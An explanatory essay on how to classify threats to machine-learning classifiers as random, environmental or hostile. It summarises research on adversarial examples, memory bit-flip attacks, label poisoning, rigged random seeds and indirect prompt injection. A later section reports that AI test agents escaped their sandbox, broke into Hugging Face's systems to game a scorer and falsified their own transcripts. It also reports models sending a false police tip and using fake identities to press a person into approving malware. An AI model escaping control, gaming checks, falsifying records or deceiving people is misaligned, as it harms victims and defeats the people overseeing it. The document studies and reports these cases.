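A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values, and √d is about 388. A random push typically has to be about 388 times as long as the attacker's to move the score as far.

Fog falls between these extremes. It changes neighbouring pixels in a similar way, so its direction can partly align with or against w even though nobody chose it. If cos θ is only −0.05, fog lowers the score about 19 times as much as a random push of the same length typically moves it.

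### From errors in noise to nearby errors

The geometry also connects the error rate in noise with the distance an attacker has to cover. The distance from a photograph to the boundary is D = s(x)/‖w‖. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on every pixel value moves the score by a normally distributed amount with standard deviation σ‖w‖. The share of noisy copies that cross the boundary is then

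μ = Φ(−D/σ), which gives D = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Suppose the classifier misreads 1% of noisy copies when σ = 0.1, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Since Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, the boundary is about 0.23 away. The noise itself has a length of about 0.1 × 388, or 39. An attacker can therefore achieve every time, with a push of 0.23, what noise some 170 times as long achieves once in a hundred tries. If all the weights are equally large, it is enough to change about 23,000 of the 150,528 values by a single step on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

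The formula assumes a flat boundary, so it might not apply to neural networks, whose boundaries are curved. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested it on networks trained on ImageNet and on CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes. For each test picture, they found the noise level at which the network misclassified 1% of noisy copies. They then searched for the nearest error with an attack that follows the gradient in small steps. Most pictures lay close to the line that the formula predicts.

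In one example, a network classified 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda picture as a miniature poodle at σ = 0.08. By the formula, the boundary with "poodle" should be 0.246 away, and an attack aimed at that label crossed it at 0.189. But an attack that accepted any wrong answer needed a distance of only 0.024. The error rate for one wrong answer can therefore be a poor guide to the distance to the nearest error of any kind.

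The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a related result for a boundary of any shape. If a classifier gets a share μ of the noisy copies wrong, and μ is below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. For a given μ, a flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible. For any classifier with 1% errors at σ = 0.1, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of an error. The theorem applies to the noisy copies rather than the clean original, but every camera picture contains some noise.

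Ford and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples need no special explanation, given how often networks fail on noisy inputs. They also suggest that researchers who study attacks and researchers who study corrupted images are working on essentially the same problem.

### Why random tests can miss it

Although errors in noise are evidence that a boundary is nearby, their absence is only weak evidence that it is far away, because the error rate μ falls very quickly as the distance D grows. If the boundary is 0.5 away and σ is 0.1, noise causes an error about once in 3.5 million tries, yet a push of 0.5 in the right direction reaches the boundary and is nearly 80 times shorter than the noise. At the same σ, the 3,000 failure-free trials that support a claimed failure rate below one in a thousand would show only that a flat boundary is at least 0.31 away.

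Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, measured this gap on several image datasets, including one of German road signs. They trained small networks to tell pairs of signs apart, and the networks classified 98.5% of test images correctly. An attack succeeded on 77% of the images. For each of these, they took the length of the smallest attack they had found and tried 2,000 random changes up to a given multiple of that length. The table shows the share of attackable images for which at least one random change altered the network's answer.

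| Greatest length of the random changes | Road-sign pictures upset |
|---|---|
| 2 times the attack | 0.36% |
| 5 times the attack | 5.1% |
| 10 times the attack | 36% |

The pattern was stronger with larger pictures. ResNet50, a standard ImageNet network, was vulnerable to attack on 94.2% of pictures, but random changes up to ten times as large as the attack's caused errors on only 2.5% of those. Sutton and colleagues prove that, near a flat boundary, the chance that a random change causes an error shrinks exponentially as the number of pixel values grows.

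The road-sign networks were nevertheless more sensitive to random changes than they would be with a flat boundary. Each picture had 2,700 values, and the formula for a flat boundary predicts that random changes ten times as long as the attack would change the network's answer for only about one picture in 5,000. The real boundaries may curve towards the picture in other directions, or the attack software may have missed some shorter attacks.

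Sutton and colleagues also describe a case in which random tests do reveal the weakness. If typical pictures lie closer to the boundary as the number of values grows, noise pushes a constant share of them across it. Engineers would normally want to avoid such a classifier because it makes frequent errors. A modest margin between the pictures and the boundary removes most of these errors, but it also hides the weakness from tests that use only noise.

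### Changes that a classifier should notice

A larger distance to the boundary is not always better, because some changes to an input also change its correct label. If a vandal repaints a "50" as an "80", a classifier that still answers "50" is wrong about what the sign now shows. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, call a change safe if it preserves the correct label and unsafe if it alters it. They applied noise, motion blur and extra colour saturation to a picture of a rose hip. Each changed some pixel value by 240 steps out of 255, but people would still recognise the fruit. A fourth change of the same size produced a picture of something else. A limit on size alone therefore cannot allow the first three changes and exclude the fourth.

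They propose a measure that takes account of direction as well. A direction u is unsafe for a picture x if a long enough move along it changes the correct label, and g(x, u) is the length at which that happens. The threat from a change δ is

max over unsafe u of max(δ·u, 0) / g(x, u)

A value of 1 means that δ goes as far along some unsafe direction as a change of label requires. Nobody knows all the unsafe directions, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate them from training pictures with other labels. Random noise gets a low value because very little of its length lies along any one direction, which is also why it rarely fools a linear classifier. On ImageNet, noise, blur and compression had low values despite their size, unlike changes that altered the label.

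The measure depends on what happened to the picture, not on whether a camera, the weather or an attacker caused it, so a carmaker could use one limit for all three. But the training pictures limit how good the estimate can be, and they would not include a new sign design.

### Memory bits

A particle strike and an attacker can flip the same bit. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) showed that an attacker can flip bits in a graphics processor's memory using Rowhammer, a weakness in which repeated access to one row of memory disturbs neighbouring rows. Their attacker shares the processor with the victim and has no special permissions. The victim runs an image classifier that stores its weights as 16-bit floating-point numbers.

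Flipping the top exponent bit of a typical 16-bit floating-point weight from 0 to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. One such flip cut the accuracy of ResNet50 from 80.26% to 0.08%, about the level of guessing among 1,000 classes. The accuracy of four other networks fell equally low. Flips in the mantissa lowered accuracy by no more than 0.08 percentage points in any of the five networks. A random flip in a 16-bit weight has a one in 16 chance of hitting the top exponent bit.

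The attack also depended on chance. In four sections of the memory, Lin and colleagues found only eight cells that they could flip, and they could not choose where these were. They moved the victim's data by random distances, up to 50 times per network, until a useful weight lay in a vulnerable cell. On average, it took eight attempts to remove more than 99% of a network's accuracy. None of the flips they found would have hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit weight, and two other processor models produced no flips at all. They add that a chip's susceptibility varies with conditions such as temperature, so the environment also affects whether the attack works.

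Engineers originally used error-correcting memory against chance errors. It stopped this attack because it repairs single bit flips, but it slowed machine learning programs by 3% to 10%. NVIDIA, which makes the processors, recommended it as the main defence against such attacks.

*GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) overcame that protection about a year later. It induced far more flips on four related processors, including 387 cases of two flips in the same protected word and two cases of three. The code can detect two flips in a word but not repair them, and it may "correct" three to a wrong value. With error correction switched on, the attack stopped one processor about once an hour on average, and the researchers also gained control of the system.

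The code failed mainly because there were so many flips. On the worst-affected processor, the attack caused about 94,000 flips in a quarter of a gigabyte. If these had fallen independently, about 265 words would have contained exactly two flips, and the researchers counted 306. The flips were therefore roughly independent, as assumed, but they were not rare, because an attacker can keep producing them until some fall in the same word.

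### Training labels

Wrong labels can also come from chance, circumstances or an enemy. Suppose the classifier only has to decide between "stop" and "not stop", and let p be the share of photographs of a certain appearance that really show a stop sign. If annotators swap each label by mistake with probability η, the share with the label "stop" becomes

p′ = p(1 − η) + (1 − p)η, so p′ − ½ = (1 − 2η)(p − ½)

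As long as η is below one half, p′ is on the same side of one half as p, and the more common label is still the right one. The mistakes make the two labels closer to equally common, so the classifier needs more examples to learn which one is right.

This protection depends on the mistakes being spread out. If 1,000 of 100,000 photographs are mislabeled at random, a group of 100 similar photographs contains about one wrong label. An attacker who changes 1,000 labels can mislabel every photograph in ten such groups, for instance all the stop signs with a particular sticker. The share of wrong labels is 1% in both cases, so a carmaker that monitors only this figure will not notice the difference.

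Wrong labels can cluster without an attacker. Annotators in one country may mistake another country's new stop sign for a "no entry" sign and mislabel every photograph of it. The classifier then learns the same wrong answer as it would from deliberate poisoning, because its errors depend more on whether the wrong labels are concentrated than on whether anyone intended them.

Having three people label every photograph and taking the majority label works well against independent slips. With η = 0.01, it reduces the error rate to about three in 10,000. It does little about a misunderstanding that all three annotators share, and nothing about someone who edits the file afterwards. Experts who relabel a small sample from each group just before training can find concentrated errors from either source, provided that the sample includes the affected group.

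### Random number generators

Training software uses random numbers to choose which photographs to hold back for testing, to shuffle the rest and to set the initial weights. It gets these numbers from a pseudorandom number generator, a program that calculates a random-looking sequence from a starting value called the seed. Anyone who knows the program and the seed can calculate the entire sequence.

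Suppose there are only five photographs of a rare sign and the software has a 20% chance of holding back each one. The probability that it holds back all five, so that the classifier never learns the sign, is 0.2⁵, or one in 3,125. A carmaker can usually ignore a risk that small. But someone who can set the seed only has to try a few thousand seeds to find one that excludes all five photographs, and the result looks like an accident.

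A hardware upgrade can also change the sequence that a given seed produces. In *One RNG to Rule Them All*, Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026) surveyed popular machine learning software and found that PyTorch, a widely used framework, has one generator for ordinary processors and another for graphics processors.

They found larger differences in the default seeds. Most of the software gets them from the operating system, which collects unpredictable data such as the timing of keystrokes. Keras uses a fixed piece of text, and some other tools use the time of day. JAX requires users to supply their own seed, which makes experiments easy to repeat but leaves security to the user.

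A predictable seed is harmless in many programs, but it can defeat a defence that relies on noise. Differential privacy, for example, adds noise to a calculation so that the result reveals little about any one person's data. Prabhu and colleagues describe a system for training on many users' devices that takes its seed from the server's clock. If an attacker knows the starting time to within ten seconds and the clock counts microseconds, there are only ten million possible seeds. The attacker can try them all by computer and then subtract the noise. Randomised smoothing, which adds noise to certify that a classifier is robust, has a similar weakness. Earlier work that Prabhu and colleagues cite used a manipulated random number generator to produce false guarantees.

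They classify such attacks by target: the seed, a library that the framework depends on, or the framework itself. In each case the attacker either exploits an existing flaw or tampers with the software before the user installs it. An attacker who controls the framework can do the most but is easier to detect.

Tests designed for accidental flaws give little protection against deliberate attacks. A statistical test can show that a random number generator produces too many large numbers, but a predictable sequence can pass the same test. When Prabhu and colleagues ran an existing tool for auditing privacy software, it reported about as many violations with a secure generator as with an insecure one.

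Their tool, RNGGuard, replaces insecure calls to the random number generator while a program runs. It lengthened one pass through the training data from 15 to 22 seconds in ordinary training, and increased the time by 16.5% in training with differential privacy. RNGGuard makes seeds hard to predict, but it cannot prevent an unlucky split, because a secure generator still holds back all five photographs one time in 3,125.

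### Whether defences carry over

If attacks, noise and weather all push pictures across the same boundary, a defence that moves the boundary farther from the pictures might help against all of them. Ford and colleagues compared three versions of a CIFAR-10 network. One had ordinary training, one had adversarial training (the min-max approach to attacks), and one was trained on pictures with Gaussian noise of up to σ = 0.1. The table gives the percentage of distorted pictures each version classified correctly, averaged over five strengths of distortion. Shot noise imitates the irregular arrival of light in a camera.

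| Distortion | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Low contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Average over all distortions | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

Adversarial training also worked well against noise and some kinds of blur, but it made fog much more harmful. In the heaviest fog, accuracy was 76.6% with ordinary training and 44.2% with adversarial training. This drop is not visible in the average in the last row, which includes many distortions that resemble noise. Ford and colleagues do not explain the result. Fog and low contrast shrink the differences between pixels across the whole picture, so a network that has learned to ignore small differences may have too little information left to classify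 the picture.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. The network with ordinary training was about 95% accurate on clean pictures and 94.7% accurate under the mildest loss of contrast. The adversarially trained network was 86.7% accurate under the same mild distortion, which suggests a drop of about eight percentage points in nearly perfect conditions. The adversarially trained network dates from 2017 and worked on tiny pictures, so the drop may be different for a modern road-sign classifier.

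Evidence is mixed on the reverse, whether training with noise protects against attacks. Ford and colleagues found that it moved the nearest errors further away, though less than adversarial training did. On ImageNet, training with noise of up to σ = 0.4 lowered accuracy on clean pictures only from 75.9% to 74.2%. Sutton and colleagues found that even strong noise in training barely reduced the number of CIFAR-10 pictures open to attack and lowered accuracy a lot. A boundary can move outwards and still be within an attacker's reach, so the two groups' different measures may explain part of the disagreement.

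The benefit of training with noise can be fragile even against noise. When Ford and colleagues added noise to pictures just before classification, their ImageNet network trained with noise classified 67.5% correctly, against 40.3% for the ordinary network. When the noisy pictures were stored as compressed JPEG files, the figures were 40.3% and 36.6%, so most of the advantage disappeared. The compression made changes that people could hardly see, and nobody had designed it to cause errors. A carmaker that trains its classifier against sensor noise could lose the benefit by changing how its cameras save pictures.

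Noise can still be useful as a quick check on defences against attackers. Ford and colleagues tested several published defences that only appeared to work because they made gradients uninformative, and none of them reduced errors on noisy inputs. A real increase in the distance to the decision boundary would usually have reduced those errors. The check can also be misleading. An adversarially trained network for handwritten digits resisted small changes to every pixel, probably by rounding each one to black or white, but when Ford and colleagues replaced random pixels with specks of noise, its accuracy was 27.5%, compared with 81.4% for an ordinary network.

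## Why a single event can belong to several classes

The three classes would overlap even if threats never shared a weakness, because the labels describe different properties of an event. "Random" describes the statistical form of a disturbance, "environmental" its origin and "hostile" the intention behind it. A single event can have a form, an origin and an intention, so it can belong to several classes, just as a car can be red, electric and imported.

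### Eight combinations

A disturbance is random if it follows a probability distribution that does not depend on the model's weak points, environmental if it comes from outside the system, and hostile if someone behind it wants the system to fail or leak information. Answering yes or no for each label gives 2³ = 8 combinations, and the table has a road-sign example of each.

| Random form | Outside origin | Hostile intention | Road-sign case | Labels that fit |
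|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Someone who wants self-driving cars to fail throws paint at signs without aiming | All three (empty on a stricter definition of "hostile") |
| Yes | Yes | No | A cosmic-ray particle flips a bit in the chip's memory | Random, environmental |
| Yes | No | Yes | An angry technician adds random numbers to the model's parameters | Random, hostile (empty on a stricter definition of "hostile") |
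| Yes | No | No | The camera's own electronics add noise to a picture | Random |
| No | Yes | Yes | A stranger moves tape around a stop sign until a car drives past it | Environmental, hostile |
| No | Yes | No | A country redesigns its stop sign | Environmental |
| No | No | Yes | An engineer plants a backdoor in the training data | Hostile |
| No | No | No | A programmer makes a mistake in the code that crops the pictures | None |

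Of the eight combinations, three fit exactly one label, four fit two or three, and one fits none. Every combination has an example if "hostile" refers only to intention. If the word also requires the attacker to adapt to the model, two combinations are impossible by definition, because a disturbance can't both depend on the model's weak points and be independent of them.

Narrower definitions remove some of the overlap. If "hostile" covers only attackers who adapt, and "environmental" covers only changes that nobody aimed at the system, then the tape is purely hostile. But the particle strike still belongs to two classes, and the cropping mistake still belongs to none. The paint-thrower and the angry technician now count as random threats, like camera noise, even though the carmaker would want to know about the sabotage.

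An assessor could also give each event at most one label by asking the questions in a fixed order and stopping at the first "yes". If intention comes first, the paint-thrower and the stranger with the tape are both labelled hostile, and the label no longer shows that only one of them is aiming. This order also starts with the question hardest to answer from a photograph and a log file.

The other two questions are also difficult. As in SEMA, whether the technician is inside the system depends on where the analyst draws the boundary. Fog is not in the table because its form depends on the period considered. During one drive, it is a single condition that affects every photograph. Over thirty winters, a weather service can say how often it occurs, and that frequency does not depend on the model.

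### Whether a checklist needs exclusive classes

The overlap may not matter to a practising engineer who uses the classes as a checklist to avoid forgetting threats. The checklist has to cover the threats, but it doesn't have to separate them. Considering tape under both "environmental" and "hostile" wastes a few minutes of the carmaker's time, but if the carmaker considers it under neither, it may not find out about the problem until a car fails to stop.

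In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) collected 74 existing classifications of AI risks and observed that many of them put comprehensiveness ahead of mutual exclusivity. Their own scheme has overlapping domains, and they recommend its list of 24 kinds of harm as a checklist for design reviews. ISO/IEC 27005 also uses overlapping classes and gives some threats several letters.

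This is a good answer to the complaint about overlap, but it works only if the classes cover every threat, and these three don't. The cropping mistake fits none of them, and neither does a technician installing the wrong model file by accident. The carmaker could add a fourth heading, "other", which would give every threat a place but wouldn't remind anyone of a particular one. "Mistakes in development and operation" would be more useful, because reviewers would know where to look.

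Overlap also makes incident counts easy to misread. Suppose the carmaker records 100 incidents and labels 40 of them random, 50 environmental and 30 hostile, with some labelled both environmental and hostile. Of these 120 labels, at least 20 are second or third labels on the same incidents, and more than 20 if some incidents have no label. The count of 30 hostile incidents is correct, but a manager would be wrong to read the three figures as shares of a whole, because some incidents are counted more than once.

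### Instructions in the surroundings

An attacker can act through a system's surroundings without touching the system itself. For example, an assistant built on a language model may have access to a user's email and read web pages on request. The software typically gives the model the user's request and the page's text in one sequence. Developers can mark the page as content rather than instructions and train the model to respect the mark, but the page is still the same kind of text as the request. If someone has hidden a sentence in the page that tells assistants to forward the user's messages, the model may follow it. The sentence can be white text on a white background, so that human visitors don't see it.

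NIST's taxonomy calls this attack indirect prompt injection. It is hostile because the attacker intends it, and environmental because it comes from a page the assistant reads. The attacker needs no access to the assistant and may not know who uses it. The victims are whoever happens to ask about that page, so a list of them could look random. An analyst can therefore answer "yes" to all three questions, each about a different part of the same event.

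The same weakness can cause harm when nobody planned it. A page about repairing a computer might tell readers to delete a certain folder. If a user only asks for a summary of the page and the assistant deletes the folder, it has again followed an instruction in its surroundings, but the person who wrote the instruction meant to help.

### Accidents that an attacker can use

Suppose a fault in the car's main computer makes it switch to an older backup model, which has no protection against stickers. This happens on one day in 100. The chance that an attack coincides with the fault on a given day is

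P(fault and attack) = P(fault) × P(attack | fault)

If someone puts up a sticker on one day in 100, without knowing which model is running, the sticker and the fault coincide on 0.01 × 0.01 of days, which is one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. If the attacker can tell when the backup is running and always attacks then, P(attack | fault) is 1 and the two coincide on three or four days a year. Multiplying the overall rates of attack and fault assumes that the attacker behaves like a random threat.

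Afterwards, the carmaker could record the event as hostile because of the sticker or as random because of the fault, but either label would omit a cause the carmaker could address. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) cites an older scheme for human error that avoids this by separating unsafe acts, such as errors of skill, from the conditions that lead to them, such as environmental factors. The paper also discusses a request in a draft European code of practice for the "chain of events" behind an incident. A chain can include a fault, fog and an attack, each classified separately.

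### Attacks that look like noise

Nobody can observe an intention directly, so a defender has to infer it. Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should count:

P(attack | data) / P(chance | data) = [P(attack) / P(chance)] × [P(data | attack) / P(data | chance)]

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. For the rare sign whose five photographs are all held back by the training software, the ratio is 3,125, because a fair random split does this once in 3,125 times and someone who chooses the seed can make it happen every time. If the carmaker had put the probability of such tampering at 1 in 10,000, it now rises to about 24%. That justifies an investigation, but an accident is still the more likely explanation.

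The calculation assumes the carmaker had a reason to check that particular sign. If it has 400 rare signs with five photographs each, the chance that an honest split leaves out at least one sign entirely is about 12%. The likelihood ratio for "some rare sign is missing" is then only about eight, and the probability of tampering remains below one in a thousand.

An attacker who wants to stay hidden will try to keep the likelihood ratio near 1. But a disturbance with exactly the same distribution as ordinary noise would do only as much damage as that noise. To do more, the attacker has to make the disturbance differ from chance somewhere, and hopes that the defender measures something else. In the seed example, the number of photographs held back is normal, and only checking which ones were held back would reveal anything unusual.

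If someone wears sunglasses that defeat a face recognition system, that single event is equally consistent with an attack and an innocent act. If they try a different pair each time the system recognises them, that is evidence that they are searching for a pair that works, since someone who only wants shade has no reason to change sunglasses based on whether the system recognises them.

### When no hostile person is behind the attack

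In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a model that software runs in a loop so that it can take many actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, Hugging Face reported an intrusion by an autonomous AI system, but it did not know which model was involved. It referred to an attacker and informed law enforcement. Cameron writes in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face believed for five days that it was under criminal attack.

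On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that the models were its own. It had been testing how well they could exploit software flaws, with some safeguards reduced for the purpose, and the agents had escaped their isolated test environment. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI described the agents' behaviour as misaligned with their assigned tasks and wrote of dangerous actions "that no human directed". According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, the company at first understood the event mainly as a security issue, and only later as a case of models resorting to misaligned strategies on hard tasks.

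Hugging Face, the victim, saw an outside attack that searched for weak points, while OpenAI, the operator, saw an unwanted malfunction in its own research systems. The two companies could have agreed on the facts and still classified the event differently. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* attributes the event's novelty to the model's speed and autonomy, not to the moves it made. Hugging Face therefore could not have determined from a log of those moves whether a criminal was behind them.

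*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, provides the best evidence about the agents' motives. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 took part in the attack. OpenAI had first reported that the agents wanted the test's solutions. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly after information about the program that scored their answers, because they expected it to reject correct answers obtained by cheating. OpenAI later explained that its version of the scorer made no such check, so the agents gained nothing by the break-in.

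METR's conclusion has limits. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' written reasoning, but had to rely for much of the analysis on AI tools they describe as often unreliable. The agents had also looked for ways to falsify their own records, and METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Even an unaltered transcript is only evidence of what led to an action, because a model's written reasoning may be incomplete.

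"Accident" is a poor word for what the agents did. METR quotes reasoning from agents that recognised the attack as outside the scope of their task and joined in anyway. "Malice" doesn't fit either. Infosecurity Magazine's *You Are Not the Target of AI Agents* presents Hugging Face as a shortcut to the agents' goal, and the law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a rogue agent may be pursuing its assigned goal by methods beyond its authority. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor interviewed in Stokel-Walker's *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (2026), rejects even the word "rogue", because the system did what its operators had asked and cheated to do it. The 2004 taxonomy of faults can classify such a case because it separates deliberate action from harmful intent. A scheme with one "hostile" class would include the agents if "hostile" means a goal-directed search for weak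 points, but not if it means that somebody wished the victim harm.

The incident also began with an accident. METR reports that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat usually had tasks that were unintentionally impossible. OpenAI's figures support this. Its models had never solved any of 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The faulty tasks gave agents that were already running, rather than an outside attacker, a reason to look for another way to succeed.

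Messages in the agents' environment also contributed. OpenAI found that agents did not consistently distrust goals passed on by other agents. One agent paused after reasoning that it should not cause unauthorised harm to real infrastructure, but another then told it to proceed and gave it a six-minute deadline. Instructions hidden in web pages exploit a similar weakness, but here the instructions came from another agent.

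Hugging Face ran into the problem of hidden intention when it investigated the attack. Its staff tried to use commercial AI models for the analysis, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator's requests from an intruder's. The company had to use a model on its own computers instead.

Others classified the event differently again. In *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) compared it with the Morris worm, a self-spreading program from 1988 that was also an experiment that escaped the lab. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks the same actions would probably have broken US computer crime law if a person had performed them. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate testing and safeguards (IBTimes UK, *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI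 Agents Hacked Hugging Face*). No court has tested the allegations, but if they are right, the main fault was human carelessness, which none of the three classes covers.

Several smaller incidents are also hard to classify. Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) includes one in which the AI company Anthropic had a model invent and perform tasks on randomly selected web pages. The model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a police website in Philadelphia. The tip ended up as spam, but a detective who read it would have taken it for a hoax. Chance determined which page the model used but not the false statement it sent, and nobody at Anthropic had wanted to mislead the police.

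In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, another Anthropic model created fake identities to press a real person into approving malware. It was very hard to divert, even after Anthropic had told it that it was dealing with real people. The model behaved more like a typical attacker, although its goal came from the test. In a third case, the research group Transluce found apparent attempts by AI agents to hack a Canadian government website, but could not say with confidence whose agents they were. The Canadian government had a record of the attempts but did not know their source or whether there was any intention behind them.

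### Coding cause and intent separately

Slattery and colleagues avoid the fault in the three labels by asking separate questions about each risk. Their AI Risk Repository, led by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, contains 1,725 risks from the 74 classifications. They coded 1,480 of these by the entity that causes the risk, by intent and by timing. Each risk gets exactly one answer to each question, and any answer to one question can be combined with any answer to the others.

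| Question | Shares of coded risks |
|---|---|
| Entity | AI 42%, human 38%, other 21% |
| Intent | Intentional 35%, unintentional 35%, other about 30% |
| Timing | Before deployment 13%, after deployment 62%, other 25% |

The 30% for intent is what remains after subtracting the other two shares. The preprint of *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) gave similar shares of 34%, 35% and 31%. A risk goes under "other" when its source does not make clear whether it is intentional. The category therefore mostly measures how often earlier writers left intent unclear, and it may contain many risks that are hostile in some cases and accidental in others. All the shares describe what people have written about, not how often anything happens.

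"Intentional" here means that the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, which is broader than "hostile". For example, it covers an engineer who knowingly chose a camera that performs badly in fog. The definition also doesn't specify whose goal counts. The break-in at Hugging Face was an expected outcome of the agents' goal but not of OpenAI's test, so a coder could justify labelling it either intentional or unintentional.

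Fog fits the entity categories less well. *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, on the MIT AI Risk Initiative's website, puts risks with "some other reason" under "other". But the 2026 article reserves "other" for interactions between people and AI and for unclear causes, and the cause of fog is clear.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative also applies the scheme to reported incidents and classifies about half of them as intentional. That share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. It can't be compared directly with the 35%, because it is a share of events rather than of kinds of risk. It is also a weak guide to how often a road-sign classifier will face an attacker, because people report incidents voluntarily and fraud and fake videos are prominent among the reports.

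A language model does the coding. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study in which two experts, and then eight models, classified the same ten incidents. On entity, intent and timing, every model agreed with the experts' final decisions more often than the experts had first agreed with each other. The sample was small, and everyone worked only from the same reports. Agreement shows that coders read a report the same way, but the report itself may be wrong about what happened. A coder who had only Hugging Face's disclosure of 16 July would probably have marked the break-in as intentional, but OpenAI's announcement five days later would have given that coder a reason to change the classification.

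## Using the classes to decide which defences come first

A carmaker can't afford every defence against misread road signs, so it has to decide which to buy first. In the simplest procedure, its engineers list the threats in each of the three classes, estimate how often each threat will occur and how much harm it will do, and multiply the two figures to get an expected yearly loss. They then add up the losses in each class and spend the budget on the class with the highest total. MITRE (2020), a US research organisation, teaches a related method for computer systems, which produces a ranked list of threats and a list of mitigations.

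A ranking of classes shows where the losses come from, but the carmaker is choosing between defences. The value of a defence is the total loss it prevents across all the classes.

### When the ranking picks the worse defence

The figures in this example are invented. The carmaker expects to lose 20 million dollars a year to random threats, 60 million to environmental ones and 40 million to hostile ones. Defence A is a better camera for fog and snow, which halves the environmental loss. Defence B costs the same and compares every sign the classifier reads with a map of known signs. It can catch a misreading whatever the cause, and it cuts the loss in each class by 30%.

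| Class | Expected loss | Saved by A | Saved by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 20 | 0 | 6 |
| Environmental | 60 | 30 | 18 |
| Hostile | 40 | 0 | 12 |
| Total | 120 | 30 | 36 |

The environmental class ranks first, and A saves more in that class than B, so the carmaker buys A. But B would have saved six million dollars more in total. The engineers had all the figures they needed but ignored the savings outside the top class, so better estimates would not have prevented this mistake.

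Adding up each defence's savings works as long as the carmaker buys only one. If it buys both, the savings overlap. A leaves an environmental loss of 30, and B then removes 30% of that, or 9, instead of the 18 it would remove alone. Together they save 57, not 66. With a larger budget, the engineers therefore need to compare combinations of defences.

### When attackers change route

The table is based on the assumption that the threats stay the same after the carmaker installs a defence. That is reasonable for fog, which doesn't change in response to a defence. But an attacker who finds that the map check defeats stickers may turn to temporary signs at roadworks, which the map doesn't include, or tamper with the map itself.

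Suppose this reduces B's hostile saving from 12 to 4. B then saves 6 + 18 + 4 = 28, two million dollars less than A. The procedure based on classes picks A either way, but it is right here only by luck, because it doesn't account for how attackers respond.

B saves 24 in the random and environmental classes, so it beats A if it also saves more than 6 in the hostile class. The carmaker's engineers only have to judge whether attackers will undo more than half of the original hostile saving of 12, not predict their response exactly.

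### When events count twice

An event that belongs to two classes can also distort the choice. Suppose some attackers put their stickers up at foggy junctions, and the engineers log the resulting losses as both environmental and hostile. If these losses come to 24 million dollars a year, the class totals still add up to 120 million, but the carmaker loses only 96 million because the 24 million is counted twice.

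Assume again that attackers do not respond to the defences. B saves 30% of 96, or 28.8, while A still saves 30 if it halves the losses at foggy junctions along with the other environmental losses. Double counting had made B look better than A. In this example, A saves more than B once the shared losses exceed 20. The engineers can keep both labels on an event, but they should count its losses only once when they calculate what a defence would save.

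### Cox's criticism of the product formula

Risk analysts had a long argument about attackers who respond to defences after the US Department of Homeland Security had to set priorities for protecting infrastructure against terrorism. Several of the methods in use relied on one formula:

Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds, and consequence is the harm if it does. The carmaker's expected loss has the same form.

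Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, argued that such scores cannot tell a defender how best to divide its resources. One reason is that the formula ignores correlations between the three factors. Take two junctions where a misread sign costs 10 units. At the first, a sticker works 80% of the time on dull days and 20% on bright ones, and half the days are dull. An attacker strikes there on half the days. At the second, a sticker always works 50% of the time, and an attacker strikes on 60% of days. Multiplying the averages gives these risks per day:

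- First junction: 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5
- Second junction: 0.6 × 0.5 × 10 = 3

But if the attacker at the first junction strikes only on dull days, the true risk there is 0.5 × 0.8 × 10 = 4. The first junction then needs protection more urgently, even though every average in the calculation was correct.

Cox also objected that risks calculated this way do not add up. An attacker with time for only one junction a night poses less risk to two junctions together than the sum of their separate scores. He considered the numbers themselves subjective and ambiguous too. As an alternative, he recommended models with two levels, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses. If d is a defence and a is an attack, the defender solves

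min over d of L(d, a*(d)), where a*(d) = the attack a that maximises G(d, a)

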